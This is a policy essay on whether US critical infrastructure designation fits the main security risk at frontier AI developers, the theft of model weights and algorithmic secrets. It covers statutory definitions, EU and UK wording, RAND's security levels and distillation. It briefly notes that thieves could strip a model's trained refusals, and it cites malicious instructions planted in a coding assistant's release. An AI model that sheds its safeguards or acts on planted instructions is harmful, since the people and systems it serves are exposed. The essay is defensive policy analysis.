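# Critical infrastructure protection and the secrecy of AI model weights

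## Critical infrastructure status, model weights and the argument for a mismatch

Critical infrastructure protection is the branch of public policy that tries to keep essential services running, such as electricity, drinking water, hospitals, payments and telephone networks. Its present American form dates from a directive President Clinton issued in 1998, and the statutory definition still in use dates from the weeks after the 11 September 2001 attacks. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest current level of ability, have no sector of their own in this system. Some advocacy groups want to change that because government offices, banks and the armed forces have come to rely on AI, and foreign states have good reason to steal it.

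When a power station stops, the people it serves lose their electricity, but when someone copies an AI model's weights, the model keeps working and its users notice nothing. A policy designed around outages may or may not help with copying.

### Availability, integrity and confidentiality

Security engineers usually divide security into three properties: availability, integrity and confidentiality. Availability means that people can use a system or its data when they need it. A cash machine that is out of order lacks availability, even though the money in the account is safe. Integrity means that nobody has altered the system or its data without authorisation. A pupil who breaks into the school's computer and changes a grade has damaged integrity. Confidentiality means that information reaches only those authorised to have it. A stranger who reads a patient's medical file has breached confidentiality,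 even if the file is still complete and correct.

An attacker can damage confidentiality, integrity or availability without affecting the other two. *The Invisible Backbone* (2026), a report by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes an attack on availability, the Iranian strikes on Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026. It also describes an attack on integrity in July 2025, when an intruder slipped malicious instructions into the official release of an Amazon coding assistant with 964,000 installations. The attack failed only because the instructions contained a syntax error. Stealing a model's weights would be an attack on confidentiality. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports no confirmed and publicly documented case of this as of December 2025, although leading AI companies had suffered other breaches.

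### Model weights and algorithmic secrets

A current AI model consists of a very large file of numbers, called the model weights, and a comparatively short program that combines them with whatever the user types. The weights start out more or less random. During training, the developer's computers repeatedly make small adjustments that improve the output, until the weights hold the model's abilities. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, puts the cost of training a frontier model at hundreds of millions of dollars and describes the weights as the end product of that investment.

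The weights file isn't tied to the building where the model was trained. Anyone who has the weights, a program that can read them and enough suitable chips can run the model, and running a model takes far less computing than training one. So a thief obtains most of what the developer paid for. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, close accounts and correct faults, but it can't do any of this with a stolen copy, and it can't recall the copy. The weights also contain safeguards, because the model has been trained to refuse certain requests, but *AI Security Priorities* warns that a thief could remove these and pass on an unrestricted version.

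Algorithmic secrets are the unpublished methods, code and know-how for training and running models, such as which mixtures of data work, which experiments failed and how to keep thousands of chips busy at once. They are spread across documents, code and the memories of staff, which makes them harder to secure than a single file. Someone who steals only the methods must still pay for a training run. But the methods may improve every later model, while stolen weights fall behind as newer models appear. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) gives a developer's handling of new algorithmic secrets as an example of something a regulator might oversee even though it is unrelated to the properties of any particular model.

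A rival can also copy a model's abilities without breaking in, through distillation. The rival sends the model a large number of questions and trains a new model on the answers. An April 2026 White House memorandum, cited by Americans for Responsible Innovation, described "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American frontier models.

### How the US system works

The federal government sorts critical infrastructure into 16 sectors, including energy, water, health care, financial services and information technology. Each has a lead department or agency, officially called a sector risk management agency. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which Congress established within the Department of Homeland Security in 2018, coordinates work across the sectors and leads eight of them. Private firms own much of the infrastructure, and the Congressional Research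 Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026) describes the government's arrangement with them as a set of voluntary partnerships: councils where companies and officials talk in confidence, centres that pool information about threats, and free security services from CISA.

That arrangement is somewhat unsettled. In March 2025 the Department of Homeland Security ended the legal framework for the confidential talks, and soon afterwards an executive order called on states and local governments to take more responsibility. The department introduced a replacement framework, ANCHOR-CI, in July 2026. According to a former homeland security official in CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, ANCHOR-CI allows CISA to call companies together at short notice and allows CISA's director to add individual companies to existing sectors.

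The sectors are also very broad. In *Critical Risks*, a Mercatus Center policy brief, Mittelsteadt (2024) found that official documents count hotels, casinos and the makers of perfume and vehicle paint as critical industries. Mittelsteadt attributes this breadth to the framework having developed to spread information about threats after 2001, a purpose for which broad coverage made sense.

Designation, the government's decision to treat an industry as a critical infrastructure sector, is therefore a poor guide to a company's legal obligations. Casinos and nuclear power stations both belong to designated sectors, but nuclear stations must meet federal security regulations under the Atomic Energy Act. Electricity companies must follow standards for protecting the grid from cyber and physical attack. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a study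 for the research institute RAND, examined these regimes along with others for health records, payment cards and classified contracts. The duties come from particular laws, contracts or industry rules, so adding an industry to the list of sectors does not create them and removing it would not in itself lift them.

One statute, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, does connect the two. It lets CISA require organisations in the designated sectors to report cyber incidents, and Americans for Responsible Innovation expects that designating AI would bring developers under it. Its practical force is uncertain. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) pointed out in June that, four years after the Act passed, there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident.

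### The status of AI in December 2026

No president has designated AI as a critical infrastructure sector. In August 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote that AI "lacks formal recognition as critical infrastructure", and CyberScoop still counted 16 sectors that month. No designation appears to have followed by early December. The White House set up an AI task force in the autumn, but Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, reported on 2 November that CISA was missing from it, which experts thought could hamper its work with infrastructure operators. Meanwhile, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, published on 3 December, describe AI as fast becoming integral to the core functioning of American infrastructure.

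Even without an AI sector, much of the industry could plausibly fall under the existing information technology sector, and CISA could use its power to add individual companies. Matt Hayden, a former assistant secretary of homeland security, told CyberScoop that he expected at least frontier models to come under the system one day, through a new sector or an existing one. Bob Kolasky, formerly of CISA and a co-author of *Load-Bearing*, told CyberScoop that he expected the same of data centre operators and companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

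The word "designation" now also has a use unrelated to critical infrastructure status. An executive order of June 2026 provides for the government to designate certain very capable systems as "covered frontier models", using benchmarks that may remain classified, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. This label does not make a model critical infrastructure. Participation is voluntary, and the order does not require developers to obtain a licence or clearance before release, according to Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026). Mayer Brown's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026) lists protecting American intellectual property from theft among the order's aims. Federal policy on AI theft has therefore begun to develop without critical infrastructure status.

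### The mismatch argument

The case against using that status to deal with theft can be put in four premises.

1. The law defines critical status by the harm that follows when a system stops functioning.
2. The main danger at frontier AI developers is copying, and copying leaves the function intact.
3. The tools that come with the status serve continuity of service.
4. Such tools do little against copying and sometimes make it easier.

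*Conclusion:* critical infrastructure status does not fit the main security problem of frontier AI developers.

No author seems to have set out all four in print, so the argument is a reconstruction from parts. Mittelsteadt comes closest to the conclusion, calling current policy "simply unfit for any AI regulatory task", but that complaint is about breadth and unclear priorities and has little to do with secrecy. *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) comes closer on substance. It objects that AI data centres have mostly counted as ordinary data centres and ordinary critical infrastructure, with no separate security requirements, although an intruder there could extract the weights. Someone who shares that objection could just as well want to add such requirements within the existing system.

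Americans for Responsible Innovation starts from similar facts but makes the opposite recommendation. It argues that the AI industry should be designated as critical infrastructure because it faces threats that existing federal frameworks were not designed to address, including weight theft and distillation. When the White House revised its policy in 2024, it declined to create a sector for the bioeconomy on the ground that its risks were not unique enough. The group argues that AI meets this test because nothing in other sectors resembles the theft of weights. Whether a threat's novelty counts for or against using an old framework depends on what the framework can do about the threat, which premises 3 and 4 address.

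Premise 1 has the clearest textual support, since the statute refers to the "incapacity or destruction" of systems and assets. CISA's own test for a new sector is also whether disruption would be debilitating. The agency's recent change of emphasis has not altered this. Its acting director, Nick Andersen, spoke of turning from broad sectors to "crown jewels", which GovCIO Media's *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure* describes as the systems whose disruption could do the most harm. But the definition only determines which industries belong on the list, not what the government may do for them afterwards, so premise 3 needs its own evidence.

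Premise 2 is a judgement about relative danger. According to War on the Rocks (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has publicly described Chinese industrial espionage as a primary concern for leading AI companies. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, focuses on weight theft. Mitch and colleagues add that commercial incentives may not be enough to make developers defend themselves against the most capable states. However, there is no confirmed case of weight theft, so the premise rests on what thieves could gain and on what they have done in other industries. The word "main" is also open to question. In the 2025 talk *Security*, Lisa Thiergart called weight theft the reason people often give for securing frontier AI and said there were others. If hospitals and armies come to depend more on a few models, an outage or a corrupted model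 would matter more relative to a theft.

Copying a model leaves the original working, as the second half of the premise holds, but the theft may disrupt other systems. A policy memo addressed to CISA, *Supporting Security of Large AI Models Against Theft*, warned that theft of large models could raise the risk to critical infrastructure. For example, a thief could use a stolen model to break into a water company's computers, so that a loss of confidentiality in one industry leads to a loss of availability in another. Defenders of designation can use this risk to argue that the critical infrastructure system should be concerned with model theft. Their argument gives the government a reason to care about theft but no tool for preventing it.

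The evidence for premise 3 is mixed, so the premise is safest as a claim about emphasis. Resilience, the ability to keep or quickly regain function when parts fail, has become a leading aim of the system. The Congressional Research Service describes a long shift towards measures, such as built-in redundancy, that make any single component less critical. This aim suits the threat that officials have most in mind, which is disruption. Montgomery (2026) told a House committee that the Chinese campaign Volt Typhoon hid inside American transport, power and water networks in order to disrupt them in a future crisis. But the benefits CyberScoop lists for a designated industry include network monitoring and real-time threat intelligence as well as help with continuity, and monitoring that detects intruders is useful against copying as well as disruption.

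Some infrastructure rules do guard against theft, as critics might point out. Mitch and colleagues include a federal programme for high-risk chemical plants whose purpose was to reduce sabotage, theft and misuse. But that programme rested on its own legal authority, which a designation of AI would not reproduce, so it falls outside the premise's wording, "that come with the status". The premise still holds, but the conclusion then applies only to designation. It gives no reason to oppose a law that required AI developers to keep their weights secret, even one that CISA enforced.

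Premise 4 is the boldest of the four and has the least published support. Its weaker claim is that continuity tools do little to prevent copying, and its stronger claim is that they sometimes help the thief. The stronger claim seems most plausible for redundancy. A second transformer makes a power grid safer because an attacker must destroy both. A second copy of a model's weights in another data centre keeps the service running if the first site fails, but a thief needs only one copy and can choose the less well-guarded site.

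## How the law defines critical infrastructure by loss of function

Premise 1 of the mismatch argument depends on a one-sentence definition that Congress passed in October 2001, now in the U.S. Code's *Critical infrastructures protection* provision (Title 42, section 5195c). The definition's role was modest at first, since it applies only within that section, and the section's one practical measure was a national centre for simulating infrastructure failures. Congress authorised $20 million for the centre for the 2002 fiscal year.

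Later statutes and presidential directives borrowed the wording, and the Congressional Research Service describes it as a common reference point for the many agencies involved. Kolasky writes in *Examining Critical Infrastructure Definitions and Priorities* that a president can't redefine critical infrastructure without a change in the law but can direct how officials interpret the definition.

### The definition clause by clause

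The definition begins with "systems and assets, whether physical or virtual". An AI model easily meets this part, because the weights file is a virtual asset and the servers and software that answer users' requests make up a system.

The asset must also be "so vital to the United States" that its loss would harm the country. This is a high threshold in principle, but officials have mostly identified critical infrastructure by whole sectors. Kolasky points out that these sectors contain more than 300,000 water and wastewater facilities and about 100,000 schools.

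The next part of the definition is its trigger, "incapacity or destruction", and Congress defined neither word. In ordinary English, destruction leaves nothing usable, and incapacity means that a system can't do its job.

The last part of the definition is that the loss "would have" a "debilitating impact" on at least one of the country's main interests, which are its security, its economic security, and the health or safety of its people. Because the wording is conditional, someone applying the definition imagines the asset gone and estimates the damage. No attack needs to have happened, and it doesn't matter whether the imagined loss is caused by a flood or a hacker.

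Theft of a frontier model could plausibly satisfy the consequence clause, because a hostile state might use its copy to attack American computer networks or design weapons, and the damage to security might be severe. But the definition covers only harm that results from incapacity or destruction, so the theft would qualify only if copying amounts to one of these.

### Whether a stolen model meets the trigger

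On the ordinary reading, stealing a copy of a model's weights does not cause a loss of function, because the original still works. The rest of the statutory section supports this reading. Congress declared it national policy that any disruption of critical infrastructure should be "rare, brief, geographically limited in effect" and manageable. Those adjectives suit an outage better than the theft of a file, which is permanent and can't be confined to one region.

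Congress also used a different word when it was concerned about secrecy. The Federal Information Security Management Act of 2002, which dealt with the government's own computers, lists unauthorised "disclosure" as a harm alongside "disruption" and "destruction". A presidential directive repeated these harms a year later. If destroying information already included disclosing it, there would have been no need to list disclosure separately.

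A lawyer could answer that theft falls within the definition because the vital asset is the secret, not the file. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the owner of a trade secret loses the property interest in it once others may use the data. By analogy, a thief who copies the weights destroys the secret, even though the file is unchanged. The word "virtual" helps this argument a little, because it shows that Congress was thinking of things without a physical form.

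The argument treats two different assets as one. Hospitals or the armed forces rely on a working model, which still works after the theft. The theft ends the developer's exclusive possession, but that is a legal and commercial position and hardly a "system" or "asset" of the kind the section describes. The same argument would make any sufficiently important trade secret, such as a chip design or the recipe for a jet-engine alloy, critical infrastructure. Some people might welcome that, but Congress gave no sign of intending it in a section about reliable services.

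After a theft of model weights, the developer's controls continue to work on its own servers. One could argue that the theft incapacitates those controls because they don't reach the copy, but failing to prevent one bad outcome is different from being out of action.

The ordinary reading is therefore much stronger, and premise 1 holds for the American definition. But the premise has a narrower effect than one might expect. The test concerns a hypothetical outage, so a model could qualify because hospitals or the armed forces would suffer badly if it stopped working. It would still be critical infrastructure if someone copied it, and officials could try to help prevent the copying. Similarly, banks qualify because payments might stop, but the government can still warn them about data thieves.

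The definition excludes models that nobody yet depends on. A developer may hold an unreleased model that is more capable than anything on sale. Destroying it would be a disaster for the company but would have little effect on the country, so the model fails the test, even though it may be the one a foreign intelligence service would most like to have.

### How the wording changed between 1996 and 2024

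President Clinton had used the phrase "incapacity or destruction" before the 2001 Act, in Executive Order 13010 of July 1996, which the Federalist Society's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* quotes. In 1998, the White House's *Presidential Decision Directive/NSC-63* (PDD-63) defined critical infrastructure as the systems "essential to the minimum operations of the economy and government". This definition makes function even more central, because it covers only what the country needs to keep going at all.

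PDD-63 also set a goal that any "interruptions or manipulations" of critical functions be brief, infrequent and manageable. Manipulation affects a system's integrity, so Clinton's officials were concerned with more than outages. Congress reused most of the goal's wording in 2001 but replaced "interruptions or manipulations" with "disruption".

Secrecy is a minor subject in PDD-63. Among several studies related to information sharing between companies and the government, Clinton ordered one on how to protect trade secrets and other confidential business data. The worry was probably that companies would not disclose their weaknesses if the secrets they shared might leak.

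The White House's *Homeland Security Presidential Directive/HSPD-7* (2003) comes closest to covering theft. In it, President George W. Bush told agencies to guard against efforts to "destroy, incapacitate, or exploit" critical infrastructure. A state that copies an American model and runs it is exploiting the model, in the everyday sense of the word, without damaging it.

Bush almost certainly used "exploit" to mean turning an asset into a weapon. The directive is about terrorism, and it gives priority to infrastructure that terrorists could exploit to cause "catastrophic health effects or mass casualties". The recent model was the 11 September attacks, which Kolasky describes as an attack on critical infrastructure that used critical infrastructure, namely the aviation system; the hijackers needed working aeroplanes. This kind of exploitation is still closer to model theft than anything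 in the statute, because a thief might want the weights to use as a weapon. However, HSPD-7 kept the 2001 definition unchanged, and President Obama replaced the directive in 2013.

In 2019, CISA published a list of 55 "National Critical Functions", which it defined as functions so vital that their "disruption, corruption, or dysfunction" would be debilitating. The word "corruption" meant that the definition again covered integrity. *National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience* (Biden, 2024), often called NSM-22, went back to "incapacity or destruction".

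| Year | Text | Words for the harm | What they protect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Executive Order 13010 | Incapacity or destruction | Availability |
| 1998 | White House, PDD-63 | Interruptions or manipulations | Availability and integrity |
| 2001 | U.S. Code, section 5195c | Incapacity or destruction | Availability |
| 2003 | White House, HSPD-7 | Destroy, incapacitate or exploit | Availability, and protection from use as a weapon |
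| 2019 | CISA, National Critical Functions | Disruption, corruption or dysfunction | Availability and integrity |
| 2024 | Biden, NSM-22 | Incapacity or destruction | Availability |

Confidentiality probably never entered the definition because copying posed little threat to the industries on the early lists. No one can steal a reservoir or a railway by copying it. Where secrecy did matter, as with patient records, lawmakers dealt with it in separate rules.

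### Protecting assets and keeping functions going

The Congressional Research Service distinguishes resilience from asset protection, which means finding the most important facilities and making them harder to attack. For a town with one water treatment plant, asset protection might mean a higher fence and better locks, while resilience might mean a pipe to the next town's water supply.

Asset protection grew out of the theory of strategic bombing. Between the world wars, British and American theorists speculated that destroying an enemy's industrial infrastructure could win a war with few losses. During the Second World War, Allied planners looked for the factories whose loss would cripple the Axis economies, but often found that those economies adapted. After 2001, American officials similarly had to identify which of their own country's assets to protect. The Department of Homeland Security's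 list of key assets grew from 160 entries in 2003 to 77,069, including petting zoos, in 2006.

Congress responded in 2007 by requiring a separate classified list of assets whose disruption or destruction would be catastrophic. From 2009 the department assessed candidates by four consequences: deaths, economic loss, the length of any mass evacuation, and effects on national security. By May 2021 the list held 1,404 assets, 88 of them in the top category. Kolasky, who ran the centre responsible for the list from 2018 to 2022, recalls that it always fell short when he tried to use it to set priorities after hurricanes and during the COVID-19 pandemic.

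Model theft would count on such a scale, if at all, mainly under national security and perhaps under economic loss. It would not count under evacuations, because copying a file does not force people to leave a city.

Asset protection and resilience share a definition of critical infrastructure, but asset protection is more useful for keeping secrets. Although it was designed to prevent sabotage, its locks, guards and strict login controls can also keep out intruders who want to copy an asset. Resilience helps much less because its main benefit is recovery, and a developer can't recover a secret once a rival has it.

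The balance between identifying particular assets and building resilience shifts from one administration to the next. Obama's 2013 directive emphasised resilience. NSM-22 put more weight on identifying particular assets again, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The 2024 National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience* (2024). More recently, the government has moved its cybersecurity strategy away from prevention and towards resilience, according to Geller (2026), in *Major critical infrastructure disruptions are inevitable, acting CISA chief says*. Of the two directions, this is the less helpful for AI developers.

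### How CISA decides what is critical

CISA doesn't apply the statutory definition directly when it considers a new sector. It uses five questions from a report that the Department of Homeland Security (2021) sent to the president:

1. Do the assets, systems or networks belong together logically?
2. Do they perform a common function for the economy, government or society?
3. Could disruption have debilitating effects on security, the economy, or public health or safety?
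4. Are there risks that existing policies and institutions don't fully deal with?
5. Do the main participants need a lasting partnership beyond those they already have?

The department's report recommends a new sector only if the answer to all five questions is yes. The third question repeats the loss-of-function test, but the fourth covers any kind of risk, including theft. Theft can therefore help justify a new sector, but only for an industry that also passes the loss-of-function test.

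The campaign to designate AI follows this pattern. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues, according to SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* (2026), that AI is interwoven with public and private services and that one attack could have cascading effects across several industries. This is the group's answer to the third question, and its answer to the fourth is that weight theft has no counterpart in other sectors.

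Good answers don't guarantee that an industry will be made a sector. The Department of Homeland Security describes the choice as partly a qualitative judgement. Its report raised the possibility of sectors for the bioeconomy and space, but Biden added neither, as Nextgov's *Critical infrastructure blueprint gets long-awaited update but maintains status quo* (2024) reported. Still, the list of sectors is easier to change than the definition. By the department's count, the government changed the list at least 12 times between 1996 and 2017.

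The most recent of those changes made election infrastructure a subsector, after Russian interference in the 2016 campaign. Officials feared tampering at least as much as an outage, which shows they have been willing to read the definition broadly. But tampering is much easier than copying to describe as a loss of function, because an election with a falsified count has failed.

As CISA has turned from broad sectors to "crown jewels", it has also begun to single out companies. Andersen, the acting director, said in November 2026 that the agency had picked about 100 for talks on strengthening their systems (Starks, 2026, *How CISA is prioritizing companies for talks about security improvements*). CISA started with companies whose functions a government working group considered most important to the economy, public health and safety, and national security. It then checked them against five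 to six years of intelligence about what foreign hackers seemed to value, and approached the companies that met both criteria.

A frontier developer would probably do well on the intelligence test because foreign states are interested in its work, but it would also need to provide an important enough function. The talks are about continuity, and Andersen described them as supporting a strategy centred on resilience, with assessments of how well each company could isolate its systems and recover.

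In remarks reported by GovCIO Media, acting director Andersen also said, "The things that go into AI and make it work are probably critical," giving communications infrastructure and data centres as examples. Andersen described AI itself as derived from that infrastructure. On this view, a data centre is critical because it can stop working, and the weights inside it benefit from whatever protection the building receives. This fits the statute's emphasis on function, but it may soon seem dated if other industries come to depend on particular models as they now depend on particular data centres.

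### Who is covered and what follows

Some provisions on agencies' duties to the sectors are broader than the definition. A law that took effect in 2021 makes each sector's lead agency responsible for recommending measures against the "destruction, compromise, and disruption" of systems and assets. Security engineers normally call a system compromised if an attacker can read or copy what is on it. A lead agency for AI could therefore recommend measures against weight theft within its mandate, but the provision would not let it compel anyone to adopt them.

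Likewise, Biden's memorandum describes critical infrastructure only in terms of incapacity or destruction, but it puts the Department of Justice, including the FBI, in charge of counterintelligence for critical infrastructure. It also calls minimum security requirements a primary federal responsibility, though Kolasky cautions that the authority to impose them is limited.

Theft of model weights could meet the harm test for one existing list of critical infrastructure. In 2013 Obama ordered officials to identify critical infrastructure where a cybersecurity incident could have catastrophic regional or national effects. Weight theft is a cybersecurity incident, and the order doesn't require the incident to stop anything from working. But a company's systems must first count as critical infrastructure, and it would be hard for an AI developer to qualify because the order excluded commercial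 information technology products and consumer information technology services. Kolasky puts the list in the low hundreds of companies, largely in energy, telecommunications and finance.

### EU and UK wording

The EU divides the subject between two directives, both adopted in December 2022. The Critical Entities Resilience Directive is closer to the American definition. It covers organisations that provide an "essential service", meaning one crucial for vital societal functions, economic activities, public health and safety, or the environment. It defines an "incident" as an event that significantly disrupts such a service or could do so. If someone copies a model and the service continues, the copying is not an incident under this definition.

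The other directive, NIS2, deals with cybersecurity and covers organisations mainly on the basis of their industry and size. Its annexes list cloud computing and data centre providers, but not AI developers as such. It also covers some smaller organisations, for instance where disruption of their service could significantly affect public safety. None of these criteria involves confidentiality.

NIS2 requires covered organisations to manage risks to the security of the computer systems they use, which it defines as the systems' ability to resist events that compromise the "availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality" of data or services. Model weights are data, so a company that sells cloud computing in the EU and also trains models must consider theft of weights from the systems it uses in its operations, even if the theft would interrupt nothing. A company that only trains models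 might fall outside NIS2, however valuable its weights were. The Critical Entities Resilience Directive leaves most duties for digital infrastructure to NIS2, so its narrower definition of an incident doesn't limit these duties.

The British definition of critical national infrastructure, which is set by government policy and not by statute, is the most favourable to including theft. It covers critical elements of infrastructure whose "loss or compromise" could cause major harm to the availability, integrity or delivery of essential services, or could have a significant impact on national security, national defence or the functioning of the state. The second condition does not require a service to stop, so the theft of a frontier model from a British data centre could well meet it.

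An official would still have to accept that the model, or the place that holds it, is a critical element of infrastructure. The government took a step towards this in September 2024, when it gave data centres critical national infrastructure status. That status brings government support more than legal duties. The binding rules are mainly in regulations from 2018, which have their own list of covered services and, like NIS2, include confidentiality in their definition of security. Premise 1 is therefore weakest in the UK, where a compromise can cause the harm that makes something critical even if every service keeps running.

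## Why copying model weights differs from interrupting a service

A ransomware attack on a hospital and a theft of model weights can both begin with a stolen password or an unpatched server, but they differ in what happens afterwards. Premise 2 of the mismatch argument depends on that difference and on the claim that copying is the main danger at frontier AI developers.

### An outage and a theft compared

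The owner of a failed service usually learns of the failure within minutes because customers complain. Ransomware attackers even tell their victims about the attack, since they want to be paid. *Securing AI Model Weights*, the RAND (2024) study by Nevo and colleagues, reports that the WannaCry ransomware infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries, and the victims would almost certainly have noticed.

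Copying a file does not interrupt a service. Linwei Ding, an engineer at Google, began uploading confidential files to a personal account in May 2022, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026), but prosecutors did not charge him until March 2024. RAND found that most intrusions by highly skilled groups last for years before anyone discovers them. Someone who steals weights also has reasons to keep the theft quiet. Banerjee argues in *Dave Banerjee's Shortform* that a thief would not profit from offering the stolen model to the public, and describes how a developer could test a suspicious service with a secret passphrase that the developer's own model would recognise.

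Intruders who plan an outage may also hide for a long time, as the Volt Typhoon hackers did in American power and water networks. But the outage would be obvious, while a developer might never find out that its weights had been stolen.

An outage stops the owner from using the asset, at least temporarily, but a developer whose weights are copied can keep selling access to the model. Measures of downtime or service quality would not show the loss.

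Recovering from an outage means restoring what is missing. If an attacker wipes a company's servers, the company can set up clean machines, load its latest backup and reconnect its customers. This can be slow and expensive. RAND cites an estimate of more than $10 billion for the total damage from NotPetya, an attack that wiped data at many organisations. But a victim with a good backup can eventually return to roughly where it was.

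A thief who copies model weights leaves the developer's files intact, so restoring a backup would not undo the theft. A bank can make a stolen card number worthless by canceling it, and a company can do the same to a stolen password by changing it, because both work only while a system accepts them. Stolen weights can't be canceled this way, because the thief can run them on computers the developer doesn't control. Training a better model may restore the developer's lead, but the stolen model would remain as capable as before.

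Encryption is a partial exception, because a thief who takes an encrypted file without the key gains very little. But the developer must have encrypted the file before the theft, so encryption is a form of prevention. Anthropic has made the same point about open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, writing that "once weights are released they cannot be withdrawn".

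The harm also falls on different people. An outage mostly hurts those who depend on the service, and because they are often paying customers, the company has a commercial reason to prevent it. The developer suffers if a competitor uses stolen weights, but if a hostile state or a criminal group uses them for cyberattacks, the victims may never have used the model. Companies tend to spend too little on preventing harm to strangers. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a summary of a talk by a former member of Anthropic's security staff, lists misaligned incentives among the obstacles to better protection. The contrast is one of degree, since a long power cut also hurts people who have no contract with the electricity company.

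The harm from an outage begins at once, grows by the hour and mostly stops when the service returns. The harm from stolen weights may not begin on the first day, because the thief must first get the model running. It can then grow as the thief removes safeguards, adapts the model or passes copies to others. It may fade as the model ages, but the owner cannot end it by repairing its own systems.

A fast response therefore helps a developer only if it comes before the copying finishes. The size of the file can give the developer some time. RAND assumed that frontier weights take up terabytes and that their size makes unauthorised copying easier to notice. One terabyte takes about 13 minutes to transfer at ten gigabits per second, but about three months at one megabit per second. An intruder who copies slowly to avoid attention has to remain undetected for much longer.

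### RAND's attack vectors and security levels

The same RAND study provides the framework now commonly used to discuss protecting weights. It draws on interviews with 32 experts, among them national security officials, staff of frontier AI companies and specialists in insider threats. It lists 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting at the weights, in nine categories. These include software flaws, stolen login details, compromised suppliers, bribed employees and physical break-ins. The study includes a vector if the researchers found evidence that it had worked against real systems, if most of the experts who commented thought it likely to emerge, or if several experts knew of cases that were not public.

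The experts then estimated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how likely each of five kinds of attacker would be to succeed with each vector against an average technology company. The authors treated any score above 1 as feasible. They assigned each defence to the lowest security level whose attacker could feasibly use the vector the defence was meant to stop, and adjusted the results after further discussion with the experts. Eight of the vectors were feasible only for state-level attackers.

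Each of the five security levels specifies which attackers would fail to steal the weights. The measures for each level are the authors' estimate of the minimum needed to stop those attackers.

| Level | Attackers the system can probably stop | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Multifactor login, records of access |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
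| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Tightly restricted access, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Isolated storage, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage cut off from outside networks except for production use, eight independent layers |

The scale concerns confidentiality. The study deliberately excludes the protection of a model's integrity and availability, so a developer's security level does not show how reliable its service is. A developer could reach SL5 and still suffer frequent outages.

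The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a leading state's top-priority operation. They also disagreed about whether a developer had to limit access to the weights to a few dozen people or fewer. The study concluded that SL5 was not achievable in 2024 and would probably require help from the national security community.

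RAND also gave a reason to doubt that critical infrastructure status would bring developers to those levels. In 2023, American intelligence agencies had assessed that several foreign services could penetrate and disrupt various kinds of US infrastructure. RAND inferred from this that the requirements and resources for critical infrastructure sectors were not enough to consistently protect them from foreign states.

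### Where developers stand on the scale

In 2025, AI developers mostly did not claim that their security could protect against states. Google DeepMind said it had implemented SL2, according to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, an outside assessment that found the claim credible but SL2 inadequate for the models of the time. xAI claimed its measures were enough to stop a motivated non-state thief. OpenAI said it had "sufficiently minimized" the risks but did not say which attackers it could withstand, and the assessment guessed that it was slightly above SL2.

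*We read every lab's safety plan so you don't have to* (2025) quotes Anthropic's standard for its more dangerous models as requiring weights to be "highly protected against non-state attackers". This sounds close to RAND's SL3, except that SL3 explicitly covers insiders. The outside assessment noted that Anthropic had added an exclusion for some insiders just before it had to meet the standard.

By 2026, *Closing the AI Security Gap* placed frontier AI companies broadly at SL3. The talk by the former Anthropic employee, apparently from 2024, had placed most of them at SL2 or SL3, so the improvement may have been modest. It also estimated that reaching SL5 could take five years of research and development. Outsiders rely heavily on what the companies choose to publish, so an error of one level in either direction would not be surprising.

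If the SL3 estimate is about right, a leading foreign intelligence service that tried to steal weights would have a good chance of succeeding. This supports premise 2 more than the record of past thefts does, because it concerns a capable attacker facing defences designed for weaker ones. It doesn't show whether theft is a greater danger than an outage.

### Algorithmic secrets

Even perfect security for a model's weights would not protect everything a rival might want. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's framework to algorithmic secrets. As one measure of their value, it reports that better methods halved the computing needed to reach a given level of performance in language models about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. On that trend, a developer that obtained two years' worth of improvements could train an equally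 good model with an eighth of the computing.

Nobody can memorise a file of several terabytes, but a researcher can easily remember that a particular training method worked, and limits on outgoing data can't stop them from telling someone. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated human and organisational weaknesses as highly feasible routes for attackers at every level of skill. Some leaks involve no spy, because employees reveal secrets in conference talks and casual conversations.

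The main defence is compartmentalisation, or dividing the work so that few people know the whole of an important method. At the highest levels of protection, a company might also need to vet staff to government standards and restrict its researchers' travel and communication. These measures disrupt daily research more than locking up the weights does. They also have little to do with keeping a service running, which is usually easier when more people know how the system works.

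### Distillation and NSTM-4

Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, copies the other model's abilities without taking its weights file or the methods used to build it. Each answer goes to a customer who appears entitled to it, and the harm comes from collecting many answers together. RAND counted distillation among its 38 attack vectors, but isolating the weights does not prevent it, because a commercial model has to answer questions.

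Distillation is also common in legitimate research. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that it is often used to produce synthetic training data, and that people largely accept it when the researchers are not trying to build a commercial competitor. The dispute is therefore mainly about who distills a model, for what purpose, and whether they deceive the developer.

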